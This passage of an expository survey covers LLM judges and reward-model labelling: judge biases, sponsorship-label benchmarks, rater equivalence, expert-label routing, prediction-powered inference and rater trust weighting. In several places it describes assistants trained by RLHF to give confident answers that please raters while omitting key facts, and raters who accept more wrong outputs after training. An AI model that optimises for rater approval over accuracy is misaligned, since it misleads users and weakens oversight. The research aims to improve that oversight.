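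Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer and that more detailed instructions don't solve the problem. But their results are more encouraging for recent models that reason before they answer. On the same test, GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, and a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons first lost 13.8, compared with 49.3 for the version without reasoning.

The researchers also took questions that a judge had answered wrongly by itself and used its wrong answer as the replacement. The judge's accuracy was almost the same with the original reference or the replacement. A judge therefore seems able to use a correct fact even when its own answer would have been wrong. Judges mainly have trouble with facts that contradict something they have learned very firmly.

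The judge model has no memory of an individual borrower's contract, but an early repayment fee in that contract may conflict with a general belief that early repayment saves money. A developer can test whether the fee clause affects the judge's preference between two responses by replacing it with a clause that allows free early repayment. If the preference stays the same, the fee clause did not affect it.

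### Judges that can search and run code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built an LLM judge that can use tools to check the two responses it compares. A language model first decides which tools suit the responses. The fact-checking tool splits each response into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. Two other tools run code to check programs and arithmetic. The model then reads the results and picks a response. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary LLM judge decides.

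To test the fact-checker, the researchers generated pairs of long factual answers with GPT-4o-mini and planted errors in one answer of each pair. They measured how often a judge preferred the other answer:

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked only which text is better | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with detailed instructions that include writing its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

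Non-experts chose correctly about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The tools helped the judge a lot when its prompt was simple, but a better prompt produced most of the same gain without adding any facts. GPT-4o apparently already contained much of the relevant knowledge, but the simple prompt didn't elicit it.

A judge may also catch planted errors more easily than errors an assistant makes on its own, because a model has no particular tendency to accept the planted ones as true. Findeis and colleagues report that tools improved accuracy in many cases, but not all, across factual, coding and mathematical tasks. The language model also judges whether a search result supports a claim, so a misreading at that step directly affects the label.

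### Criteria and instructions

With expert criteria, such as those physicians wrote for HealthBench, the judge doesn't have to work out what matters, but it still has to recognise whether a response meets each criterion. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) sensibly suggest using the judge only for what a scoring guide can define, and ordinary code for anything with a known right answer. For example, a program can check whether a response gives the correct fee, while a judge assesses whether the explanation is clear.

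Telling the model to answer as a wise or fully informed person would is the easiest method and adds the least information. It can bring out knowledge the model already has, as the detailed prompt did for GPT-4o, but not facts the model lacks, such as whether this borrower's contract carries a fee. The model may then guess what an informed person would know.

None of these studies tested that exact instruction, but two tested similar ones. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, told judges to ignore the length and order of the responses. On a mix of benchmarks, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 61.7%, but simply averaging the verdicts over both orders gave 60.0%. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, told four judges that they were experts in scientific literature. Adding a warning against favouring longer answers left at least 97% of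 the verdicts unchanged.

### Citations without the sources

Hou and colleagues mainly studied how citations affect preferences. Their larger dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. The four LLM judges saw the citations but couldn't open the papers.

The researchers measured the diversity of an answer's citations by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of citations that go to each source. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites the same paper four times scores 0. They then estimated how this diversity and the number of citations affected an answer's chance of winning, controlling for its length and how much of its content was missing from the other answer.

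When an answer's advantage in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the LLM judges. People preferred fewer citations overall, by 3.5 points. Among the judges, Skywork, a model trained specifically to compare responses, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, while two others showed no significant preference.

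When raters can't open an answer's sources, a varied list of them is a reasonable sign that the answer is well researched. Variety affects LLM judges more strongly than people, perhaps because the LLMs have no better evidence. But the analysis is correlational and doesn't include data on whether people read the papers. A clean test would give the same LLM judges the cited passages and check whether their preference for variety shrinks. Without such a test, a developer who trains an assistant on these judges' labels risks teaching it to spread its citations over more papers, whether or not the papers support its claims.

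### How a sponsorship label changes preferences

An informed judge should also change its preferences as people do when they learn something. Ai, Liu and colleagues tested this directly in *LLMAdBench*, a benchmark published in September 2026, by comparing people's preferences with those of eight LLM judges, with and without a sponsorship label on an advertisement in an answer.

They took 258 real conversations with ChatGPT models and matched each with a relevant advertisement. They then made four versions of the assistant's answer, with the advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared all six pairs of versions, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked. Each time, they answered six questions: which version read more naturally, made the advertisement easier to notice, kept the answer more useful, made them more likely to click,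 felt more trustworthy and was better overall. This gave 18,576 judgements in total.

The benchmark summarises these votes with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and for any preference for the version shown first. Each of the four positions gets a score, and the scores add up to 1, so a position that people neither favour nor avoid scores 0.25. If we ignore ties and display order, the share of people who prefer the end to a late position is the end's score divided by the sum of the two positions' scores.

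People liked the late position best without the label and the end best with it. The table gives the overall preference scores. The last column is the change in the end's lead over the late position, measured as ln(end score / late score), which is on the same scale as a reward model's scores.

| Rater | Late, no label | End, no label | Late, labelled | End, labelled | Change in the end's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
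| People | 0.352 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.364 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.351 | 0.376 | 0.250 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.371 | 0.330 | 0.250 | 0.460 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.248 | 0.488 | 0.133 | 0.657 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.177 | 0.602 | 0.077 | 0.768 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.176 | 0.688 | 0.049 | 0.846 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.176 | 0.587 | 0.049 | 0.821 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.236 | 0.549 | 0.059 | 0.838 | 1.81 |
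| Grok 4.1 | 0.260 | 0.405 | 0.068 | 0.720 | 1.92 |

When the label appeared, all eight judges' preferences shifted in the same direction as people's, and all eight agreed with people that the end was best. But seven had already favoured the end without the label, when people preferred the late position. Only Mistral Large 3 switched from late to end as people did. The judges' preferences also shifted more than people's, in some cases about three times as much. A developer who used the judges' verdicts with and without the label to estimate label bias would correct in the right direction but often by too much.

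Part of the exaggeration may come from comparing one model with a crowd. About 59% of people prefer the end to the late position once they see the label. A judge that always gives the most common answer would choose the end every time and produce a far more extreme score, even if it modeled people's preferences perfectly. The exaggeration still matters for training. With the drift penalty β at 0.5, RLHF's exact solution would multiply the odds of the end over the late position by about 2 using people's scores and by about 300 using Claude Opus 4.6's. Asking the judge to estimate what share of people would prefer each version might reduce the exaggeration, but the benchmark recorded only the judge's own choice.

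The closest matches in the table may be partly accidental. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were among the judges most swayed by the order of the two versions, and inconsistent answers pull all the scores towards 0.25. When the researchers swapped the versions and asked again, even the two steadiest judges, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.4, failed to give the same underlying verdict about 24% of the time. The average across all eight judges was 31%. The failure rate varied a lot by question. GPT-5.4 changed its overall preference in 13% of labelled comparisons, but its answer about which advertisement it would click in 52%. Nobody gave people this test, so we don't know how often they would contradict themselves.

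The judges' accuracy on single comparisons is also hard to interpret. With three possible answers, the best judge matched the human answer 48.1% of the time when the advertisement was labelled and 50.3% when it wasn't. The number of judgements implies that only one person's answer counts for each question and pair, so we can't tell how often a second person would have matched the first. When Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the conversations in half, the two halves gave very similar position scores, which shows that the averages are stable but doesn't show that individuals agree.

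The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on part of the human data. It reached 50.5% with the label and 55.8% without it, and beat every larger judge. Much of this advantage came from learning when people call a tie. In the unlabelled condition, it recognised 53% of ties, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4. When people did prefer one version, GPT-5.4 agreed with them slightly more often than the trained model did.

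The label shows that somebody paid for the text, but it also makes an advertisement in the middle of an answer easier to spot and more disruptive. Either effect could explain why people moved towards the end. A brief note before the answer saying that it contains a sponsored sentence would better separate the two explanations.

The raters were students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China, so they were also not typical users. The paper says there were 12 of them, but a table in its appendix lists 32 for the labelled condition and 30 for the unlabelled one.

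The benchmark is still good evidence that a judge can respond to a new fact in the right direction without matching people's preferences either before or after they learn it. It covers one simple fact that the judge could easily see. Predicting how reading a ten-page contract would change a borrower's choice is probably harder.

### How many raters a judge is worth

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, reached a more favourable result with a different measure. They asked 36 people in China to rate, from 1 to 5, how well ten types of advertisement would fit at 31 points in seven AI answers, then averaged the ratings for each of the 310 combinations. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with those averages. GPT-5 matched the group better than 29 of the 36 people matched the average of everyone else.

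The researchers then calculated GPT-5's rater equivalence, which is the number of people whose average rating would predict the group's view as well as GPT-5 does. They drew small committees of raters at random and compared each committee's average with the average of the remaining raters. GPT-5 did about as well as a committee of two.

This result is useful to a developer who wants to know what the average rater thinks. A single person's rating includes personal quirks, and a model trained on text and labels from many people may have fewer of them. But the average still contains the mistakes that raters share, so a judge can have a very high rater equivalence and still be a poor guide to informed interest.

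Suppose each person's rating is the sum of true quality, an error that all raters share and a personal error. These are independent, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. One judge predicts the crowd's average perfectly. Another gives the true quality plus its own error, which has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the crowd's shared error.

| Who rates | Correlation with the crowd's average | Correlation with true quality |
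|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Judge that predicts the crowd perfectly | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Judge with only its own errors | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Measured by rater equivalence, the first judge is equivalent to an unlimited number of people and the second to less than one, even though the second is a much better guide to quality. In the loan example, a judge that predicts ordinary raters well would choose the confident yes, which 70% of them prefer. That choice would look wrong only when compared with the choices of raters who had seen the contract.

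The same calculation would be more informative if it compared the judge with informed raters. A developer could estimate how many specialists, or how many ordinary people with the contract in front of them, it would take to match the judge. Xu and colleagues had no such group, and may not have needed one to study whether an advertisement fits its surroundings.

### When the judge shares the assistant's errors

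Using one language model to correct another is partly circular. The assistant learned to give a confident yes because ordinary raters liked it. The judge probably learned from similar text and labels, so it may also rate a confident yes highly. In the earlier comparison of expert and crowd labels, all three language models agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. A judge may also accept a false statement from the assistant because both models learned it from the same sources.

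Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a false claim. Fifty of those claims match the judge's own errors, so it accepts them. It catches 40 of the other 50. If training removes every error the judge catches, the number it detects falls from 40 to zero, but 60 false claims remain, including the 50 that match its own errors. Asking the same judge again won't find them.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that averaging several LLM judges improved agreement with people only modestly, while adding people to a committee improved it substantially. They suggest that the models are less independent of one another than people are. In Ai and colleagues' benchmark, a majority vote of all eight judges scored 47.9% with the label and 50.4% without it, about the same as the best single judge.

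Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. DeShong and colleagues compared five language-model judges on feedback for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, they found no detectable difference between how well two locally run models agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. But no dental hygiene expert had yet graded the feedback, and the researchers warn that judges with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. Their screening process can rule out a judge that gives unusable scores, but only independent expert grades can show whether the remaining judges are accurate.

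### Reading preferences from inside the model

A judge can give a wrong verdict even when it has the necessary information. Mukherjee and Sitaram (September 2026) looked for that information in the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from these activations, without changing the judge.

They used 50 judges and LLMBar, a benchmark whose difficult section makes the worse answer look better. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. The probes reached 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from a shortcut, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with randomly shuffled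 labels.

This suggests that the judges' activations contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect. That information is also useful for training. In one test, a small assistant trained on labels for LLMBar pairs scored 46.3% with the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with the human labels.

The gain was large on benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label and close to zero on the others. When judges scored one answer at a time against a set of criteria, probes gave no advantage. The researchers show only that the information the probe finds is present in the judge, and they don't claim that the judge uses it.

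Another limit is that the probe learns whatever preference its training labels express. If ordinary raters supply those labels, the probe will learn their shared mistakes, perhaps more faithfully than the judge did. To recover an informed preference, the developer needs labels from informed people. Training a probe may take far fewer of them than training a judge from scratch, since the researchers got useful results with 256 labels.

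### Is checking easier than answering?

The usual reply to the worry about circularity is that checking a claim can be easier than making it. Someone who could never write a correct program can still run a faulty one and see it fail. A judge could therefore correct an equally capable assistant, even if both learned from the same data.

The evidence is best for claims that a judge can test against something outside itself, such as whether the fee is in the contract or whether the interest saved was calculated correctly. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-4o judge that split long answers into single claims and searched for each one did better than people without special expertise. The experiment gives only limited evidence about mistakes that the judge and the assistant share, because the errors in it were planted. A search result or a program's output can still contradict a shared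 mistake, but whether that changes the verdict depends on the judge, as the experiments with swapped reference answers show.

The reply is weaker when the judge has no outside evidence. On JudgeBench, where only one of the two answers is correct, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the verdicts of the 50 judges were right 51.6% of the time, and the larger of their two kinds of probe reached only 54.8%. The judges seem to lack the information needed to pick the correct answer, at least in a form the probes could detect. The strongest current systems would probably do better than these open-weight models, many of which are small, but a model that can't solve a problem has little basis for choosing between two fluent solutions.

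Checking also catches false claims more reliably than omissions. Every claim in the confident yes may be true, so a tool that checks claims one by one can pass the answer even though it never mentions the early repayment fee. To notice the omission, the judge has to know that loans often carry such fees and think to look for one, which is most of what it needs to write the better answer itself. If an expert supplies a criterion such as "warns that the contract may charge for early repayment", the judge can check for that warning directly.

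Preferences are harder to check than claims or omissions. A judge can verify the facts that bear on a choice, but it can't look up whether this borrower would rather be free of debt or keep some savings, or where people would most like to see an advertisement. Its verdict on such questions is a prediction about people, which can only be checked against the preferences of people who know those facts.

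## Correcting many cheap labels with a few informed ones

An LLM judge can label millions of pairs, but finding its errors takes informed people, whose time is expensive. A developer who can pay them to label only a small share of the data has to decide which pairs they should label and how to use their labels to improve the remaining ones.

### What an informed label costs

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that handle images as well as text. They recruited general annotators, mathematicians and specialists in 30 academic subjects through the company Surge AI, and offered $250 an hour. If a comparison takes ten minutes, each label costs about $42 at that rate, so labelling 10,000 pairs once would cost about $417,000 and labelling 400 would cost about $17,000.

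Discarding samples raises the cost of each usable label. On the specialist and mathematics questions, the experts checked the reasoning in responses that had reached the right answer. They found so many flaws that the researchers dropped about 40% of the samples, so each pair they kept cost about two-thirds more than each pair they checked. But the experts caught errors that a cheap comparison with the answer key had missed.

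### Which pairs to send to an expert

An expert's label is most valuable where the cheap label is probably wrong, the expert is probably right and the mistake would matter to the user. Choosing such pairs of responses for the expert to label is called routing. A router is a rule or a small model that predicts how likely the expert is to overturn the cheap label, based on the prompt, the responses and signals such as the judge's confidence. A developer can train a router on a pilot set in which every pair has both kinds of label.

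Suppose a developer has 10,000 cheaply labelled pairs. The cheap labels are wrong on 40% of the 1,000 pairs about contracts and on 10% of the other 9,000. Experts are wrong on 5% of both kinds, and the budget covers 1,000 expert labels.

| How the developer spends the expert labels | Wrong labels that remain |
|---|---|
| Buys none | 1,300 |
| On pairs chosen at random | 1,220 |
| On 500 contract pairs and 500 others | 1,100 |
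| On all the contract pairs | 950 |

Even a router that finds only half the contract pairs removes two and a half times as many errors as random choice.

The simplest routers send experts the pairs on which the judge's confidence is low or the raters disagree. Jain and colleagues used a similar rule when they kept the AI's high-confidence verdicts and asked people about the rest. Such a rule misses confident mistakes. If nearly all raters like the confident yes about repaying a loan early, the pair looks settled and no expert sees it. Some of the pairs sent to experts should therefore be chosen at random, which can reveal errors that the rule misses.

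### Correcting an average

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as how often experts would prefer one model's responses to another's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to estimate it from many cheap predictions and a few trusted labels. The method measures the judge's error on a small sample and subtracts it from the judge's result on the large one:

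corrected share = judge's share on the large set + (experts' share − judge's share on the small set)

Suppose an LLM judge prefers model A on 62% of 10,000 items. On 400 comparable items that experts also rate, the judge prefers A on 60% and the experts on 51%. The judge's share is 9 points higher than the experts', so the corrected share for the full set is 62 − 9, or 53%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, because the judge's bias is estimated from the 400 items and subtracted.

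Its precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If we write 1 for a preference for A and 0 for B, then

variance = variance of the judge's labels / 10,000 + variance of (expert label − judge label) / 400

When the judge and the experts disagree on 25% of items, the second variance is 0.25 − 0.09², or 0.242. The standard error, the square root of the total, is about 2.5 percentage points. The 400 expert labels alone also give 2.5 points, so the 10,000 cheap labels haven't made the estimate more precise. If they disagree on only 10% of items, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

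A judge that disagrees with experts a quarter of the time still carries some information, and the simple formula wastes it by trusting the judge too much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version in which a weight, λ, sets how far to rely on the judge. In this example it becomes

corrected share = 51% + λ × (62% − 60%)

With λ at 0, the developer ignores the judge, and with λ at 1 the result is the earlier 53%. A well-chosen λ never makes the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone, and *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose it automatically. Here the best values are about 0.5 and 0.8:

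| Disagreement between judge and experts | Standard error, experts alone | With λ = 1 | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

With the best λ, the 400 expert labels are as informative as about 530 without the judge in the first case and about 1,100 in the second. At $42 a label, the judge saves about $5,500 and $29,000 respectively. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels to buy. It warns that counting predictions as trusted labels leads researchers to buy too few trusted ones.

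A developer who also trains the judge on the expert labels should not measure its error on the same items, because the judge will look more accurate on those items than on others. Setting some labels aside for training solves this but leaves fewer for the correction. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a method that consistently gives more precise results than setting labels aside.

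### Why a corrected average leaves single labels wrong

A reward model learns from individual labels, and the correction doesn't show which of them are wrong. In the example with 25% disagreement, the judge picks A where the experts pick B on 17% of items and does the reverse on 8%, which gives the nine-point bias. Among the 10,000 items, about 1,700 of the judge's votes for A and 800 of its votes for B are therefore wrong by the experts' standard.

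The developer could correct the overall share of votes for A by changing 900 randomly chosen votes for A into votes for B. But only about 250 of those votes would have been wrong and the other 650 right, so the number of wrong labels would rise from 2,500 to about 2,900. The reward model would then be trained on data with the right overall share for A but worse evidence about what makes a response good.

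Correcting averages within narrow groups, such as pairs in which one answer is much more confident, comes closer to correcting individual labels. But each group needs its own sample of informed labels. If the developer divides 400 expert labels among 20 groups, each group's correction has a standard error of about 11 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also covers the coefficients of a logistic regression, so it could estimate how much more weight the judge gives to length or confidence than experts do. This works only for a few traits that the developer has thought to measure.

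### Weighting raters by their reliability

Other methods change how much each label counts. If raters make independent mistakes and each has a known accuracy q, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each rater's vote by ln(q / (1 − q)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one rater of the first kind outvotes two of the second kind but not three.

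Usually nobody knows how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that estimates this from the raters' votes. It starts from the majority's labels, measures how often each rater matches them, recalculates the labels with each rater weighted by that match rate, and repeats until the results settle.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build reliability into the reward model itself. Each rater k has a trust value α, which multiplies the difference in reward:

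P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, a rater with a trust value of 1 prefers A 70% of the time. At 0, the rater chooses at random, and at −1 the rater prefers A only 30% of the time. Training fits the rewards and the trust values together. A rater's trust value rises if their votes often agree with the current rewards, drifts towards zero if their votes are unrelated to the rewards, and becomes negative if they keep voting the opposite way. A negative value reverses the rater's votes. The method doesn't need several raters to judge the same pair.

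Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters on control tasks, such as moving a robot arm. On one task, one of the four raters systematically preferred the worse behaviour. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time when trained with trust values, and almost never with ordinary training. A consistently wrong rater was often more useful than a random one, because the method could reverse the wrong votes, while the random votes contained no information it could use.

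The method depends on a reliable majority. Flipping the sign of every reward and trust value leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the votes alone are not enough to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all raters equally trusted, which lets the majority decide. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who votes the wrong way, but never with one reliable rater and three who vote the wrong way.

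This is a serious problem for correcting label bias, which is a mistake that most raters share. In the loan example, 70% of ordinary raters prefer the confident yes. If the same people tend to be misled on similar questions, the method will treat them as reliable and ignore or reverse the votes of those who noticed the fee. It would also assign low trust values to any experts in the pool. A developer could prevent this by fixing the experts' trust values in advance, so that the method estimates everyone else's reliability by comparison with them. Hosseini and colleagues also suggest using outside evidence to determine which direction is correct, but leave this to future work.

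A single trust value per rater is also too crude. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of everyday questions and 30% of questions about contracts, and one question in ten is about contracts. The rater is right on 84% of all questions, so the method gives their votes a high weight, including the mostly wrong ones about contracts.

### Working out what the rater believed

A rater who shares the user's aims may still give a bad label because they misunderstand what the assistant did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling that misunderstanding. If a rater praises a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, the developer should record that the rater values grasping, not what the hand actually did.

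Their theory describes each piece of behaviour by its features and assumes that its value is the sum of its features' values. The rater's score is the same sum, but over the features the rater believes are present. A developer who knows those beliefs can work out the values from the scores, then apply those values to the features that are actually present.

One of their examples concerns security flaws in computer code. In a simplified version, a rater scores four programs:

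| Program | What it really is | What the rater believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Working | 3 |
| 2 | Working and simple | Working and simple | 4 |
| 3 | Working, with a security flaw | Working | 3 |
| 4 | Working, with a security flaw | Working, with a security flaw | −2 |

The first program shows that the rater gives 3 points for working code, and the second shows that they give 1 point for simplicity. The rater missed the security flaw in the third, so any value for a security flaw, even a positive one, fits the first three scores. The fourth program shows that the rater deducts 5 points for a flaw they notice. The developer can now correct the third program's score from 3 to −2. Without the information about beliefs, the two flawed programs would suggest a penalty of only 2.5 points, the average of 0 for the missed flaw and 5 for the noticed one.

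Lang and Forré prove when this works in general. The feature beliefs behind the rater's scores must be varied enough that combining them can reproduce the true features of every possible behaviour. In the example, the rater must notice at least one security flaw. A few informed ratings could supply such cases, and the belief model would then let us apply what we learn from them to the many cases that ordinary raters misjudged. Knowing something about the values in advance, such as that two features must have opposite values, can reduce the number of cases needed.

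The harder requirement is knowing what the rater believed. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows, and if the scores still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a capable language model, and prompting or training a copy to represent the behaviour as a human rater would see it. They call part of this plan speculative, because a model told to imitate a person may change its answers while its internal features still register the flaw that the person would miss. The work is theoretical, with no experiments, and assumes that raters give exact numerical scores, although an appendix extends the theory to choices between two options.

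### Human-checked labels as examples

The largest practical test is simpler. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used human-checked labels to decide which to keep and how to relabel doubtful ones. They call the human-checked labels "gold" and the language models' labels "silver".

The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. They fetched up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each gold pair the model got wrong, and fewer for each one it got right, depending on its confidence. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Like a router, this procedure concentrates effort where the reward model is weak, but it sends the difficult pairs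 to language models instead of people.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone, then filtered the remaining pairs using that model, the best reward model from the first stage, and the language models. They kept 26 million pairs in total.

In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding filtered pairs did. In a smaller, one-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points.

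Liu and colleagues also varied what the human annotators had to work with, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes by a language model on what the user wanted and how to judge | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines, language models and other tools | 3.2 |

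Most of the benefit of human labels therefore came from the information and tools, and ordinary labels barely helped. Their 0.4-point gain is smaller than the largest difference between the sets of pairs the researchers used, which was 0.6 points. Some of the 3.2 points may come from the language models that annotators consulted, although the rules forbade relying on them entirely. Annotators also had to follow the guidelines for each pair, which Liu and colleagues concede may have suppressed minority preferences.

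Style had much less effect on the final reward models' choices. The earlier Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly on 49.3% of the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong response has the more attractive style, and the new one did so on 86.5%. The new model also had far more training data, but the failure of the 12 million unfiltered pairs suggests that quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

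Liu and colleagues then reversed the labels on some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the average score of the Llama-3.1-8B version from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were probably backwards, but they did not have people check them. The seven benchmarks largely measure correctness, safety and agreement with other people's preferences, so high scores are weaker evidence about advice that depends on a user's circumstances.

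### When the informed sample misleads

All these methods assume that errors on the informed sample resemble errors elsewhere. Routing breaks this assumption by design. Suppose the judge overrates model A by 45 points on the hardest tenth of items and by 5 points on the rest, for the same nine-point average bias as before. If the router sends only hard items to the experts, the corrected share is 62 − 45, or 17%, instead of 53%. If experts skip the hard items, as HelpSteer3's annotators did with legal and financial advice, it is 62 − 5, or 57%.

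A developer can fix the average by recording how likely each item was to reach an expert and weighting each result by the inverse of that probability. If half the expert labels come from each group, for example, the correction is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 5, which is again 9 points. But weighting can't help with kinds of items that experts never see.

Training creates another mismatch because it changes the responses. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, raters accepted a much larger share of wrong outputs after RLHF than before, so an informed sample from before training would have understated how often raters later accepted wrong outputs. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 responses, a random informed sample would show no average error to correct, even though raters badly overrate the chosen response.

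Skywork's gold labels can have this problem too, since they cover pairs from existing datasets and not the responses a new assistant will learn to write. The developer needs fresh informed labels on the assistant's current responses, including the ones the reward model scores highest, and should collect more as training proceeds. Five rounds of 400 labels at about $42 each would cost about $83,000, a fifth of the price of having experts label 10,000 pairs once.

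## Whose judgement an informed label expresses

Suppose a borrower has read the clause on early repayment and knows that paying off the loan now will save $300 in interest and cost a $500 fee. They want to repay early anyway, because being free of debt is worth more to them than $200. A lawyer comparing two answers to this borrower might prefer the one that argues against repaying. The borrower and the lawyer know the same facts, so more information won't settle whose preference should become the label. That depends on what the developer wanted from the lawyer and on who gets to decide what is good for the borrower.

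### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for acting on a rater's judgement. In the role he calls extension, raters try to give the labels that the system's designers would give if they had time. In the role of evidence, raters help the designers find out facts, such as whether a dose is correct, or attitudes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the role of authority, a representative group of raters decides how the system should behave, like a small legislature. The designers then have a reason to follow the vote even when they disagree with it.

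Existing projects use all three roles. The InstructGPT researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down labelling applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement, which fits the evidence role. Jury learning, a method from the same year, fits the authority role because the developer must choose whose votes decide a question, such as whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

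The first three columns below follow Coyne. The last applies his definitions to a question he doesn't discuss.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement | Can an expert outvote a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As noise, or as a reason to drop a rater | Only if the designers side with the expert |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong | Yes, about the fact |
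| Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample, or people who know what others think | As part of the answer, so the shares matter | No, unless the expert knows better what people think |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a conflict to settle by a fair rule, such as a majority vote | No, the expert has one vote like anyone else |

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of each. A developer who recruits a representative sample and then drops everyone who disagrees with the designers learns little about the public and gives it no say. Vague instructions have a similar effect, because raters told only to favour "helpful" responses must guess which role they are playing. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters agree so little. He worries most about companies that credit experts or the public with decisions the designers controlled, since this shifts the blame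 for any harm. But some mixtures work, as in a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

None of the three roles gives the individual user a say. Authority in Coyne's sense belongs to a population, which suits rules that affect everyone, such as whether an assistant should take sides on a disputed election. It suits private choices less well, because a representative panel has no better claim than a lawyer to decide how much being free of debt matters to one borrower.

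### One medical answer in four parts

Coyne advises developers to split a judgement into parts and give each part its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks an AI assistant whether to have another course of chemotherapy. The assistant replies briskly that patients like her live about nine months with treatment and six without, mentions a 5% risk of serious infection, and recommends treatment.

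Oncologists should check the survival figures, because their accuracy is a matter of fact and a vote among laypeople would add nothing. Oncologists can also check the 5% risk figure, but patients know better whether they would want to hear about such a risk before deciding.

Coyne gives developers a lot of freedom over tone, because there is no correct answer and the product is theirs. Developers may still want evidence from patients about how a brisk reply comes across at such a moment.

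The trade-off between length of life and comfort is different again. Let q be the value to this woman of a month on chemotherapy, as a fraction of a comfortable month. If only the months matter, treatment is better for her when

9 × q > 6, that is, when q is above two-thirds

If q is 0.9, treatment is worth 8.1 comfortable months and is better than the alternative. If q is 0.5, it is worth only 4.5, and she should decline. An oncologist can correct the estimates of nine and six months but has no special knowledge of q. Doctors may often guess it too high, given the earlier finding that they greatly overestimated how many patients put living longer first.

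An oncologist who labels the whole answer as good therefore endorses two figures and guesses a third, and the reward model cannot separate the endorsements from the guess. With separate labels, the developer could reward both the accurate figures and a different ending, in which the assistant asks what matters most to her.

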